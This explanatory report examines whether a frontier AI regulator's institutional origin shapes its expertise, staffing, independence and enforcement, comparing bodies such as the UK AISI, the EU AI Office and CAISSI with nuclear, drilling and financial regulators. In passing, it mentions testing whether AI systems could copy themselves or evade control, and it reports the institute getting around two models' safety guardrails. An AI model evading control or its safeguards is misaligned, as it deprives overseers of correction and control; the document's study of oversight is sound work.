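# Does a frontier AI regulator's institutional origin shape its capacity to oversee advanced models?

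## What does it mean for a regulator to be carved from a ministry or purpose-built?

Frontier AI regulation is public oversight of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build these models, most of them in the United States and China. Since 2023, governments have assigned this oversight to several kinds of office. Some sit inside a ministry. Elsewhere, lawmakers have given the work to an agency that already had another job, such as a financial regulator in New York and an emergency service in California. There are also proposals for an entirely new agency. These arrangements differ in institutional origin, meaning the staff, powers, budget and parent organisation from which a government creates a body.

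### Models, tests and rules

Companies that had no part in training a general-purpose AI model can build it into products that do very different tasks, such as drafting letters for an insurer, writing software for a bank and answering homework questions. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates such models separately from the products that contain them. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", which brings heavier duties, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's frontier AI law of 2025 uses a threshold of 10^26. The operation count is a crude measure of ability, but it is a convenient legal trigger because a developer knows it before anyone has tested the model.

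"Frontier model" is a looser term, because the frontier moves. A model that led the field in 2024 may be unremarkable by 2026, but frontier models are consistently broad in their uses. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), distinguished frontier AI from conventional tools because it serves many purposes rather than one specific task. This breadth also makes oversight harder. A lift inspector knows what a lift is for, but people discover a new model's abilities only by trying things with it.

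Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its public release. The developer gives testers access to the model, and the testers set it tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) research questions include how much AI can assist a cyber attack, how well a model's safeguards prevent misuse, and whether a system could copy itself or evade attempts to control it. The results go to people in the company or in government who can act on them.

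A regulator sets binding rules, inspects the firms that must follow them and punishes those that do not, while a testing institute measures and advises. One organisation can do both. The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls and publishes the data, and it also sets national safety standards. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, draws this comparison. In AI, separate organisations mostly do the two jobs.

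The Commons committee wrote that Britain's "AISI is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee the institute access to new models before release. In June 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a member of the House of Lords said the institute had found ways around the safety guardrails of two models from the American company Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos, and that Anthropic had released them regardless. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both before launch. Whatever Anthropic did with the findings, British law left the release decision to the company. The peer wanted the institute to have a statutory power to delay or prevent a launch.

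In October 2025, Baroness Lloyd of Effra was asked whether the AI Security Institute would gain binding functions. She answered for the government that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told a parliamentary committee that the institute "complements" the regulatory regimes by understanding models before deployment, and that it often speaks to Ofcom, the communications regulator (evidence published by the UK Parliament). The government's position has since begun to shift. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that the government had tabled a clause for its cyber security bill that would let it, rather than the institute, inspect AI companies and require tests.

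### Four origins

A **ministry unit** is an office that a government creates inside an existing ministry and that answers to that ministry. A body's parent department is the ministry or department that houses it, funds it or appoints its head. AISI is a ministry unit because it grew out of a taskforce that ministers set up in 2023 in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its leaders say they designed it like a startup inside government, but it had no separate legal existence and did not need an Act of Parliament to set it up.

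A **split-off regulator** is formed by separating existing staff and powers from a ministry or agency. This is usually what people mean by a regulator "carved" from its parent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is the standard case. Until January 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. Congress then moved licensing, along with its staff and rules, into a separate agency.

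A **purpose-built regulator** is a new body that lawmakers create for one regulatory job. An early example is Britain's factory inspectorate of 1833, which Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, offered as a model for thinking about AI. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but by Narayan's account they achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them. The new inspectorate began with four inspectors for thousands of mills, which Narayan himself called insufficient for the scale of the problem. A regulator created for a single job may still have very few staff.

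An **added-duty agency** is an existing agency that receives a new subject to oversee. New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will become one under the state's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The department will oversee large AI developers operating in New York, not only those in finance, as the law firm Alston & Bird pointed out.

Many regulators combine both origins. In New York, the rulemaking power goes to a new office within the department, as the law firm Wiley explained in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so a newly built team will work inside an old regulator. Congress created the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010 as a new body with one job, but many of its powers and some of its staff came from older banking agencies. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises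 general-purpose AI models, began in 2024 largely as a reorganised directorate of Commission officials, and the AI Act then gave them a job that nobody in the Commission had done before.

Classifying these regulators takes some judgement, but the most helpful test is how much existed before each was set up. A regulator is a split-off if a working regulatory staff moved into it more or less intact, and purpose-built if both the organisation and its job were new, even if it recruited heavily from older agencies. On that test, the Bureau is purpose-built and the AI Office is a ministry unit, though others could reasonably classify the Bureau differently.

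### What origin is not

Discussions of where AI oversight should sit often conflate several facts about a body that can change separately, the most visible being its current location. In July 2026 the new British prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the government announced in its fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* that responsibility for the AI Security Institute (AISI) would move to the Cabinet Office, the central department that supports the prime minister. By September the Cabinet Office was announcing the institute's senior appointments, as in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The move changed the institute's parent department but not its origin as a unit that ministers built from scratch inside a department in 2023.

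This matters for interpreting the evidence because reorganisation has effects of its own. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank, Dunlop argued that restructuring departments can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including new IT, salary alignment and lost productivity. Dunlop also noted that the old department had taken most of its three years to settle. If AISI's output dips in 2027, the move will be at least as plausible a cause as the institute's origins.

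A regulator's origin does not automatically determine its formal or actual independence. Formal independence is the legal protection a body has from political direction, such as a fixed term for its head or a budget that ministers cannot cut at will. Actual independence is how far the body decides in practice without direction from politicians or industry. The factory inspectorate of 1833 was purpose-built, but its inspectors still reported to the Home Secretary. EU law requires "complete independence" of every national data protection authority, whether the country founded a new authority or adapted an old one.

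A body's mandate, the list of things it is supposed to achieve, can also change while everything else stays the same. The American testing centre is the clearest example. The Biden administration set it up in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, without direct regulatory authority, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that it would stay within NIST. It has since taken a third name, abbreviated as CAISSI.

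The centre's job has changed, although its parent organisation has not. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government. Its tasks include evaluating American models for cyber, biological and chemical risks and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. Scholars of regulation say an organisation has conflicting mandates when it must both promote an industry and police it. CAISSI's conflict is mild because it has no power to police anybody, but the same staff now measure the dangers of companies' products and help defend those companies' commercial interests abroad.

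Britain's institute went through a similar but smaller change. Ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* describes a shift in focus towards security threats and crime, with a new team on criminal misuse.

### Four yardsticks

Asking whether a regulator's origin shapes its capacity requires a definition of capacity. Four criteria cover most of what people want from a frontier AI regulator. Outsiders can observe a measure of each, though all of these measures are imperfect.

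Expertise is the ability to judge a model without taking the developer's word for it. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, made the case for it to Parliament, arguing that the government cannot rely solely on companies to assess the risks of their own technology. A fair measure of expertise is the number of frontier models that a body has itself tested before release. However, this measure favours bodies that companies like, since access is often voluntary, and it gives shallow and deep tests equal weight.

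Staffing is the body's ability to hire and keep the people it needs. The simplest measure is the number of technical staff it employs, which for AISI is more than 100. Staffing overlaps with expertise but differs from it. A regulator may employ hundreds of lawyers and inspectors but nobody who can run an evaluation, and a handful of excellent researchers may be too few to cover every release.

Independence is the hardest to see from outside, because a body that never meets pressure looks just like one that always gives way. Central bank researchers have often counted how frequently governors leave, on the reasoning that a governor whom politicians can easily replace will listen to them. This measure works for AI bodies too. CAISSI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, according to a story ABC News carried, and the successor resigned after a few months. Low turnover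 is weaker evidence of independence, since a compliant head may stay for years.

Enforcement means making firms do what they would not otherwise do. The natural measure is the number of binding steps a body has taken against frontier developers (formal demands for information, orders and fines). A count of zero is ambiguous because firms may be complying, or the regulator may be just starting or afraid to act. A body without legal powers scores zero however skilled it is, so the count should be interpreted alongside the law.

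### The bodies that exist

The table lists six bodies that had, or were about to have, a role in overseeing frontier AI in December 2026. The year given for each is when its AI role began, which for the older agencies is long after they were founded.

| Body | AI role since | Parent | Type of origin | Binding powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 2024 | European Commission | Ministry unit | Yes, since August 2026; the powers belong to the Commission |
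| AISI (UK) | 2023 | Cabinet Office; until July 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Ministry unit | No |
| CAISSI (US) | 2023 | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Ministry unit | No |
| New York office for frontier AI | Law in force from January 2027 | New York Department of Financial Services | Added-duty agency, with a new office inside it | Yes, from January 2027 |
| California Office of Emergency Services | 2026 | Governor's office | Added-duty agency | Limited: it receives incident reports, and the attorney general seeks penalties |
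| AESIA (Spain's AI supervision agency) | 2023 | Ministry responsible for digital policy | Purpose-built regulator | Over AI systems in Spain, under EU law; the Commission supervises general-purpose models |

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In New York, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) described the department's rulemaking and enforcement authority as broad, but the department shares enforcement with the state attorney general. The law firm Davis Polk noted that the new office will enforce certain provisions against large developers and the attorney general will enforce others. California splits the work more sharply, and its emergency office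 is closer to a recipient of incident reports than a full regulator.

The three best-known bodies, the AI Office, AISI and CAISSI, all began inside a government department or the Commission and remain there. The Commission can fine a developer for refusing to hand over information, while AISI and CAISSI depend on the goodwill of the companies whose models they test. Because the three share an origin, it cannot explain this difference in power; differences in legislation explain it far better. Comparing them also cannot show what a split-off or purpose-built body would have done in their place.

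The bodies with other origins are too new or too narrow to fill this gap in the evidence. New York's law is not yet in force, California's office has had its AI duty for less than a year, and Spain's agency oversees uses of AI within Spain, not the underlying frontier models. No country has yet created a frontier AI regulator by splitting it off from a ministry. Much of the evidence on whether origin matters therefore has to come from fields where governments tried the alternatives decades ago, such as nuclear power, offshore drilling, consumer finance and data protection. Regulators in these fields are old enough to have track records, including failures, though reactors and oil rigs change much more slowly than AI models.

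## Why would a regulator's origin affect what it can do?

The record of a nuclear or banking regulator can inform AI regulation only if the causes that shaped that record would also affect an AI regulator. Sociologists, economists and political scientists have proposed several such causes. Some give reason to take a regulator out of its ministry, while others give reason to keep it there. Almost all of this research predates frontier AI, and most of it concerns American agencies or private firms.

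### What a regulator takes from its founding

In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued that the society in which an organisation is founded shapes its form, and that this form often persists despite later efforts to change it. Scholars call this imprinting, the term used in *Social Structure & Organizations*, the Talking About Organizations podcast's guide to Stinchcombe's chapter.

A regulator's founders would start with what is available: a pay scale, a reporting line, some lawyers, and whichever specialists will accept the job. New recruits learn the work from the early ones. Companies build their compliance departments around the regulator's forms and deadlines, and judges get used to its reasoning. Changing the regulator later means retraining its staff and disrupting outsiders who have adapted to it. An outdated structure may also last longer in a regulator than in a firm,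 because a firm can lose customers to rivals and a regulator rarely has any.

On this theory, the EU AI Office, which grew out of a Commission directorate, should lean towards documents and legal procedure. AISI should go on behaving like a research laboratory even if Parliament gave it powers to fine. The imprint can only form so early, though. *Social structure and organizations* (Stinchcombe, 2000, a reprint of the 1965 chapter) left out arrangements that people put together on the spur of the moment for a short-run purpose. AISI began as a taskforce, which comes close to that description, so it may carry a lighter imprint than an old department would.

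A regulator's origin affects it more directly through its staff. When a government moves a working team into a new body, the team brings its files, its knowledge of the firms and its sense of what counts as an acceptable risk. In *"The liability of newness" revisited*, a study of business start-ups, Yang and Aldrich (2017) explained why this helps at first. People who have already worked together share routines and know who knows what, so they spend less time working out how to cooperate. The same habits become a problem if the old team was too lenient with the industry, because moving to a new body does not change how an inspector reads a safety report.

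A split-off regulator should therefore start quickly but change its enforcement slowly. The head start is smaller in frontier AI than it was in nuclear power, because few officials anywhere had tested a frontier model before 2023. A government could transfer staff who can write rules or run investigations, but it would have to find model testers elsewhere.

An added-duty agency already has established habits when it takes on a new subject, and its leaders may not want that subject. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen 2011), a survey of the theory, challenges the common assumption that agencies always seek more territory. The US Environmental Protection Agency insisted that it had no authority over greenhouse gases, and the Food and Drug Administration said the same about tobacco for many years before reversing itself. An agency's leaders may prefer secure control of their existing field to taking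 on one as controversial as frontier AI.

Yang and Aldrich's results are a reason not to overstate the influence of founding conditions. They followed American businesses from the founders' earliest steps and found that only a few initial conditions lowered the risk of failure. The founders' later actions (raising more money, setting up routines, winning recognition from outsiders) mattered much more. If regulators resemble start-ups in this respect, a body with a poor beginning could recover through good management.

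### Two jobs in one ministry

A minister who must both promote and regulate an industry has to trade one job against the other, and the incentives favour promotion. The public can see a new data centre open during the minister's term, but it can't see a disaster that a regulator prevented. Economists call this a multitask problem, in which workers with two tasks put their effort into the one their employer can observe. Ambitious officials in such a ministry will tend to choose the investment team over the safety team.

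Politicians' lack of information makes the problem worse. Gersen noted that most modern models of delegation assume officials have somewhat different goals from the politicians who empower them and know more than those politicians do. A ministry's safety staff might find a serious flaw in a model while its investment staff are courting the company that built it. If both teams report to the same senior official, that official can settle the dispute privately, and Parliament may never learn of it. If the teams belonged to separate bodies, they would have to disagree in writing, and a legislative committee could ask for the letters.

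The theory predicts that a regulator inside a ministry that promotes the AI industry will act late or leniently, especially against the firms the ministry most wants to please. It predicts much less about expertise. Companies might share more with officials who also help them, which could give the ministry's testers a better view of the models. If the theory is right, CAISSI, whose staff both help companies and test their models, should continue its evaluations but publicize unwelcome results less than welcome ones.

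Even after separation, somebody in the cabinet still has to weigh growth against safety, and a finance ministry that favours growth can underfund a separate regulator as easily as a minister can overrule an internal one. Separation does change who sees the disagreement and how early. Nuclear power and offshore drilling offer the clearest tests, because governments separated the job of promoting each industry from the job of regulating its safety.

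### Politics at the moment of creation

In a 1989 chapter, the political scientist Terry Moe wrote that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective" (quoted in Wikisum's summary, *The politics of bureaucratic structure*). Moe thereby rejected an assumption behind arguments about the best place for a regulator, which is that its designers want it to work.

Moe argued that the interest groups that win a fight over a new law want an agency that pursues their goals, but know they may lose the next election. To protect the agency from their successors, they write detailed statutes, limit the number of political appointees, rely on professionals who will resist interference, and place the agency somewhere safe within government. These precautions make the agency harder to capture but also clumsier, and the winners would not choose them on technical grounds alone.

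The losing groups also shape the agency's design, because the winners usually need to compromise to pass anything. Opponents ask for structures that hinder the agency's performance and let politicians intervene in its work. They favour procedures that allow them to submit evidence, appeal and delay, and they want the agency to justify its decisions with "objective" assessments of the consequences. Presidents then add structures that give them central control, since voters hold them responsible for the whole government. One of Moe's cases was the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates American workplaces. Organised labour burdened it with mechanisms meant to force it to act, and business got a fragmented structure in return.

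Moe held that the choices made when an agency is created usually last longer and matter more than later ones. In *Power and Political Institutions*, he later explained that this is because opponents can block a new law at many points in the American system. An agency that needed a strong coalition to be created can therefore survive, along with its defects, on the support of a much weaker one.

Moe's theory suggests that a frontier AI regulator's founding law would reflect a bargain. Companies that would prefer no regulator might accept one with voluntary access to models, long consultation periods and a duty to avoid burdening innovation. A regulator bound by those terms would struggle to oversee models whether it sat inside or outside a ministry.

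In *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design*, David Lewis, another political scientist, examined when politicians place agencies beyond presidential control. He argued in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2004) that they do so mainly because Congress's goals differ from those of the current president or a likely future one.

Lewis examined five devices, each of which blocks a particular means of presidential influence over an agency. Congress can create the agency by statute, exclude it from the president's power to reorganise departments, keep its budget request out of White House review, give its leaders fixed terms, or require a balance of parties among them. A board alone does not secure independence, because a commission whose members the president can dismiss at will is nearly as responsive to the president as an ordinary bureau.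 On this account, the quick turnover at the top of CAISSI is unsurprising, since the administration could replace its head at any time.

Lewis also disagreed with Moe about why insulated agencies last. If they lasted because new laws are hard to pass, every agency created by statute should be similarly protected, yet elections do lead to abolitions. Lewis argued that insulation keeps an agency's policies close to those of the middle member of Congress, whose views shift more slowly than the presidency does, so Congress seldom wants to abolish it. His data on American agencies showed that insulated ones lived longer, but he could not observe their policies, so he assumed that insulation had this effect on them.

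Insulating regulators from politics can make policy harder to coordinate, as Harry Truman found. As a senator in the 1930s, he wanted an independent commission to regulate the waterways so that transport would not become a "political football". As president, he complained that transport policy was incoherent because so many separate bodies made it, and he came to support a single department.

These American accounts apply less well where a new government can easily pass a law. Lewis cites Moe and Michael Caldwell, who argued that formal structures do little to bind future governments in two-party parliamentary systems. A British government with a secure majority can rewrite a regulator's statute in a single session. Politicians in such systems tend to protect a policy in other ways, such as delivering its benefits early and organising the people who receive them. A statute would therefore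 protect an AI regulator less in Britain than in the United States.

Gersen stressed that lawmakers choose an agency's structure in response to the same political conditions that affect its later performance, which also complicates comparisons between agencies. If strong industry opposition tends to produce small offices in ministries friendly to industry, those offices will look weak in any comparison, and their weakness will be blamed on the ministry instead of the opposition. Moving such an office out of its ministry would then achieve little.

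### Reputation

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter offers the most serious challenge to the idea that a regulator's origin determines what it can do. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), he defined autonomy as officials acting on their own wishes and politicians deferring to them, even though the politicians would prefer something else. Officials earn this deference by building a reputation for doing something nobody else in government can do, and by cultivating supporters so varied that no party or interest group controls them.

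Carpenter's leading example is Gifford Pinchot, the chief forester in the US Department of Agriculture. In 1905 Pinchot persuaded Congress to move the national forest reserves from the Interior Department to his own, over the opposition of the Speaker of the House. He had publicised his bureau's expertise and assembled a coalition that included women's clubs, the Sierra Club, western ranchers and the National Board of Trade. After the transfer, he charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees that the 1905 act had not anticipated. In 1906 Harvey Wiley, who ran the department's Chemistry Bureau, won a national food and drug law after a twenty-year campaign backed by more than a hundred organisations.

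Both men ran offices inside an existing department that officially represented farmers. The Interior Department had more formal authority at the time, managing huge tracts of public land and distributing billions of dollars in pensions, but Carpenter judged it perhaps the weakest agency in the government.

Separate commissions did no better. The Interstate Commerce Commission was created to regulate railways, but its formal independence did not bring it analysts who could do the work. In 1913 Congress told it to value the railways' assets, a job that doubled the commission's size. Politicians expected the work to take ten years, but even crude estimates were not ready until 1933. The commission also took from 1920 to 1929 to adopt a plan for merging railway companies, and it asked Congress to take the task away in each of the three years before it did so.

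These cases show that officials in a ministry unit can gain the freedom to make their own decisions, and that a separate body can lack it. They do not prove that a ministry is a good place for a regulator. Carpenter chose departments that already existed a generation before 1900, and Wiley's twenty years is a long time given how fast AI changes. The reputations also rested on real ability, so it is difficult to say how much reputation itself added.

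Later research has broken the idea into parts that outsiders can look for. *Reputation and Public Administration* (Carpenter and Krause, 2012) defined reputation as many audiences' beliefs about an organisation's abilities, intentions, history and mission. *Defining, Mapping, and Measuring Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon) divided autonomy into forming goals independently and having the capacity to act on them. A regulator with a strong statute but few staff would have the independence without the capacity. *Bureaucratic autonomy* (Page, 2025), a review of historians' work on the subject, shifted attention from the top of the hierarchy to lower-level officials. That focus would suit frontier AI, where the people who understand test results are rarely the ones who announce them.

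The theory predicts that AISI's influence will depend on whether its evaluations remain hard to get elsewhere and whether it has supporters other than the ministers who created it, and that its move to the Cabinet Office will matter less than either.

### What separation costs

Stinchcombe's chapter also introduced the best-known warning about new organisations, the liability of newness. Yang and Aldrich restate its causes: strangers have to learn to work together, roles are unsettled, money has to come quickly, and outsiders have no reason yet to trust them. All of these would slow a new AI regulator, which would be hiring testers, writing procedures and dealing with suspicious companies at the same time.

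Researchers have disagreed about when new firms are most likely to fail. Some found that firms fail rarely in their first months and more often soon afterwards, once they have spent their initial resources, a pattern they called a liability of adolescence. Yang and Aldrich replied that most studies relied on public registers and so missed ventures that collapsed before being registered. When they included those ventures, they found a much higher early failure rate than earlier research had.

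Regulators may follow the adolescent pattern more closely, because a new one starts with a launch budget and some ministerial attention. The difficult period would come when the founding minister leaves. In Lewis's data, the risk that an American agency would end did not simply fall with age either. But regulators seldom fail as firms do, because a government that abolishes one nearly always gives its work to another body. For a regulator, the liability of newness is better understood as several years of slow work and missed cases than as a risk of abolition.

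A regulator that splits from a ministry also loses the ministry's litigators, who can face a rich company in court, and its minister, who can defend the regulator in cabinet when a company complains to the head of government. It may also lose access to classified intelligence, which matters when judging whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The new agency can try to replace this support through secondments and formal information-sharing agreements, but agreements take time to negotiate and the other side can let them lapse. The loss should be greater for a split-off than for a purpose-built regulator that has its own lawyers and never relied on a ministry.

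Small size adds to the risk. Singh and Lumsden (1990), reviewing research on why organisations die, listed smallness as a liability alongside newness. Lewis expected the same of agencies because abolishing one with a large budget, many employees and functions that affect many people provokes more political resistance. His own rough measure of size, whether an agency had its own line in the federal budget, made no clear difference. The argument may still hold for budget cuts that stop short of abolition, since a frontier AI regulator would be small and few members of the public would notice its absence. Fees from the companies it oversees would free it from the yearly budget round but make it dependent on those companies.

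### The predictions side by side

The mechanisms often lead to the same prediction on one measure and different predictions on another. For example, a regulator split off from an existing body should be better staffed early on than a purpose-built one, because it inherits staff and is less new, but it may also inherit habits that make it softer on industry.

| Mechanism | Expertise | Staffing | Independence | Enforcement | What would count against it |
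|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imprinting | Reflects the founders' professions | Later recruits resemble early ones | Early reporting lines persist | Early style outlasts new powers | A body that changes its methods soon after its mandate changes |
| Inherited staff and habits | Strong on regulation, weak on frontier models | Quick start | Old ties to industry continue | Old leniency or strictness continues | A transferred team that soon enforces very differently under the same law |
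| Conflicting mandates | Little effect | Ambitious staff prefer promotion work | Low inside a promoting ministry | Late or soft against favoured firms | No change in enforcement after separation |
| Political design | Depends on the founding bargain | Tight limits where opponents were strong | High where founders feared losing power | Slow, with many chances to appeal | An effective agency whose opponents had a veto over its design |
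| Reputation | Must come before autonomy | A good name attracts recruits | Grows with the record, wherever the body sits | Bolder as support broadens | A respected body with varied allies that politicians easily overrule |
| Liability of newness | Low at first | Slow hiring | Fragile once early support fades | Few cases in the early years | New bodies that perform as well as old ones from the start |
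| Loss of ministry support | Less access to classified knowledge | Fewer lawyers to borrow | Higher on paper, with no minister to defend it | Weaker in court | Split-off bodies that keep their access and win as often as before |
| Small size | Too few testers to cover every model | Exposed to budget cuts | Low if politicians set the budget yearly | Avoids long, costly cases | Small bodies whose budgets hold up as well as large ones in lean years |

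## What do studies of many agencies find?

Political scientists have tested some of these predictions on large groups of agencies, mostly in the United States and Western Europe. They have usually sorted the agencies by mission or legal protection, seldom by origin. Because an agency's origin affects both, the results are indirectly relevant to frontier AI.

### Regulators with more than one mission

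The theory of conflicting mandates predicts that a regulator that also does other work will regulate badly. Carrigan's doctoral dissertation, *Structured to Fail?* (2012), compared US federal agencies that combine regulation with other work to agencies that do not. Carrigan turned it into a book with the same title in 2017.

The performance scores came from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, which the White House budget office used to grade nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. Carrigan used only the part of the grade for meeting programme goals, matched 1,062 programmes to 144 agencies, and averaged each agency's scores, giving more weight to programmes with more money. An agency counted as a multiple-purpose regulator if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind.

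| Type of agency | Number of agencies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulation and other work | 38 | 47.9 |

The multiple-purpose regulators scored 9 points below all the other agencies taken together. If the two groups did not really differ, chance would produce a gap that large less than 2 times in 100. The gap was about 9.5 points whether Carrigan allowed for agencies' budgets and political leanings or for budgets and differences between departments. The multiple-purpose regulators scored 24% below other regulators and 15% below non-regulators. A Cato Institute review of the book gave these shortfalls as 32% and 17%, which are the percentages by which the other two groups scored higher.

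An obvious weakness of the grades is that officials in George W. Bush's administration awarded them. Agencies that experts rated as more conservative did better. A shift in political leaning equal to the distance between the Labor and Interior departments corresponded to a difference of about 11 points, more than the gap between the two groups of agencies. Carrigan's controls reduce this problem, but they cannot show that the examiners would have recognised good regulation. The group of agencies that only regulate is also very small.

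The multiple-purpose regulators did poorly in both their regulatory programmes, which scored 49.0 on average, and their other programmes, which scored 48.2. If their other work had weakened regulation, as the usual account of conflicting mandates holds, the regulatory programmes should have scored worse than the rest. Agencies that spent a larger share of their money on regulation also did no better or worse than those that spent a smaller share.

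Carrigan next tested whether staff in these agencies were confused about their goals. In a federal survey, 29% of employees at multiple-purpose regulators strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32% elsewhere. Allowing for this difference reduced the performance gap only from 9.5 points to 8.2. Carrigan argues that the rest arises because jobs in one agency often depend on each other. Managers can keep the jobs apart to prevent conflict, but then the teams find it harder to cooperate.

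Carrigan had three reservations about treating separation as the cure, based on the offshore drilling regulator that the US government broke up after the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill. First, the regulator's tax collectors already worked in a separate division, most of them more than a thousand miles from the Gulf, so they were unlikely to have corrupted the safety inspectors. Second, its leasing and inspection staff needed each other's information, and the government had put them together because splitting the work between two agencies had failed. Finally, presidents and Congress wanted more drilling, and a separate safety agency would have faced the same pressure.

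A later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), gives more support to the theory. It reports that federal agencies with more programmes perform worse, largely because they are more likely to need conflicting stances towards the people or firms they deal with. An office that courts AI companies as investors and also tests their models for danger has to take such conflicting stances. Carrigan's earlier category of multiple-purpose regulators was much broader and would have included one that also gave out research grants.

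### Scoring independence on paper

Researchers can measure a regulator's formal independence by reading the law, without judging its performance. The best-known measure for regulators is the index that political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi adapted from earlier work on central banks. Gilardi (2005) used it to compare regulators in seven sectors across 17 countries and found that formal independence varied widely between sectors and between countries.

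The index covers five dimensions:

- the status of the agency's head, such as the length of the term and the grounds for dismissal
- the status of its management board, on the same points
- its relationship with government and parliament, including how far it must report to them
- its financial and organisational autonomy
- the extent of its regulatory powers

Each dimension contains several questions, and each answer gets a score from 0 (least independent) to 1 (most independent). The score for a dimension is the average of its answers, and the index is the average of the five dimensions:

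Formal independence = (head + board + relationship + autonomy + powers) ÷ 5

Suppose a regulator gets half its money from government grants and half from industry fees (0.5). Ministers control its budget (0), it shares decisions about its internal structure with them (0.5), and it hires its own staff (1). Its autonomy score is the average of these, 2.0 ÷ 4 = 0.5. If it also scores 0.4 for its head, 0.4 for its board, 0.7 for its relationship with politicians and 1.0 for its powers, its index is the average of all five scores, 3.0 ÷ 5 = 0.6.

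The last dimension is questionable because what a regulator is allowed to do to companies is a separate matter from whether a minister can tell it to stop. Without this dimension, the same regulator scores 2.0 ÷ 4 = 0.5, so a sixth of its apparent independence comes from its powers over companies. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, treated powers as a separate feature for this reason. They also objected that the index's ranking of some answers has little justification, that its weights are arbitrary, and that its scoring treats the steps between answers as equal.

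They instead used a statistical model that estimates how much each question reveals about an agency's overall formal independence. They dropped four questions that did not fit, including the two on who appoints the head and the board. Rules on whether the head may hold another government post distinguished well between protected and unprotected agencies, but the source of an agency's money barely did. Funding an AI regulator through fees on developers may therefore not make its head any harder to dismiss.

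### From the statute to daily practice

Actual independence is harder to measure. Hanretty and Koop estimated it from the turnover of agency heads, using the tenures of 321 chief executives at 87 regulators in 17 Western European countries. They calculated how often a change of government led to a new chief executive within six months, and how quickly chief executives came and went in general. They combined the two figures into one score, with frequent turnover counted as low independence.

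Hanretty and Koop checked whether long tenures simply reflected obedience by looking at the 26 chief executives who had served at least 12 years. Eighteen had led agencies that had never changed heads within six months of a change of government, and the biographies of the other eight did not suggest obedience. One of the eight, Gordon Borrie, ran Britain's Office of Fair Trading for 16 years, mostly under Conservative governments, and later sat in the House of Lords as a Labour peer.

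The simple correlation between formal and actual independence was 0.03, or almost zero. A relationship appeared only after Hanretty and Koop allowed for differences between countries, especially in the rule of law and the number of parties or institutions that must agree before a government can act. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference) in formal independence then raised actual independence by about 0.2 on their scale. An increase of one standard deviation in the rule of law, roughly the gap between Spain and the United Kingdom, raised it by about 0.5.

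For example, the Greek financial markets regulator was about 2.25 points less independent than the German one. By their estimates, moving a regulator from the bottom to the top of the scale of formal independence would add only about 1.1 points. To close the gap, Greece would also need to become as law-abiding as Norway.

This modest effect is somewhat fragile. The effect of formal independence fell just short of a lenient test of statistical significance when the study counted changes of chief executive within nine or twelve months of a new government instead of six. But the data on formal independence were slightly old, which could have made the effect look smaller than it was.

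*De facto independence after delegation* (Maggetti, 2007) studied regulators' actual independence using fuzzy-set analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome instead of estimating each condition's average effect. According to Hanretty and Koop's summary, Maggetti traced actual independence to regulators' age, their membership of European networks and the number of actors who could block a government's decisions, but not to formal independence. *The independence of regulatory authorities* likewise describes formal independence as neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence.

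Maggetti also found, against expectation, that regulators were more independent of politicians in countries where business and government coordinate closely. These regulators may be able to resist ministers because they rely on the companies they regulate. Turnover among regulators' chief executives would not reveal that reliance, so high scores for independence from politicians are less reassuring in an industry as concentrated as frontier AI.

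Maggetti's finding about age would fit the theory that agencies earn their freedom by building a reputation. Hanretty and Koop found no effect of age, but warned that their data could not properly show how an agency changes as it ages. Politicians can also reverse the process. *National de-delegation in multi-level settings* (Rangoni and Thatcher, 2022) describes how national politicians in Europe politicised regulators of markets such as communications and energy after giving them significant powers.

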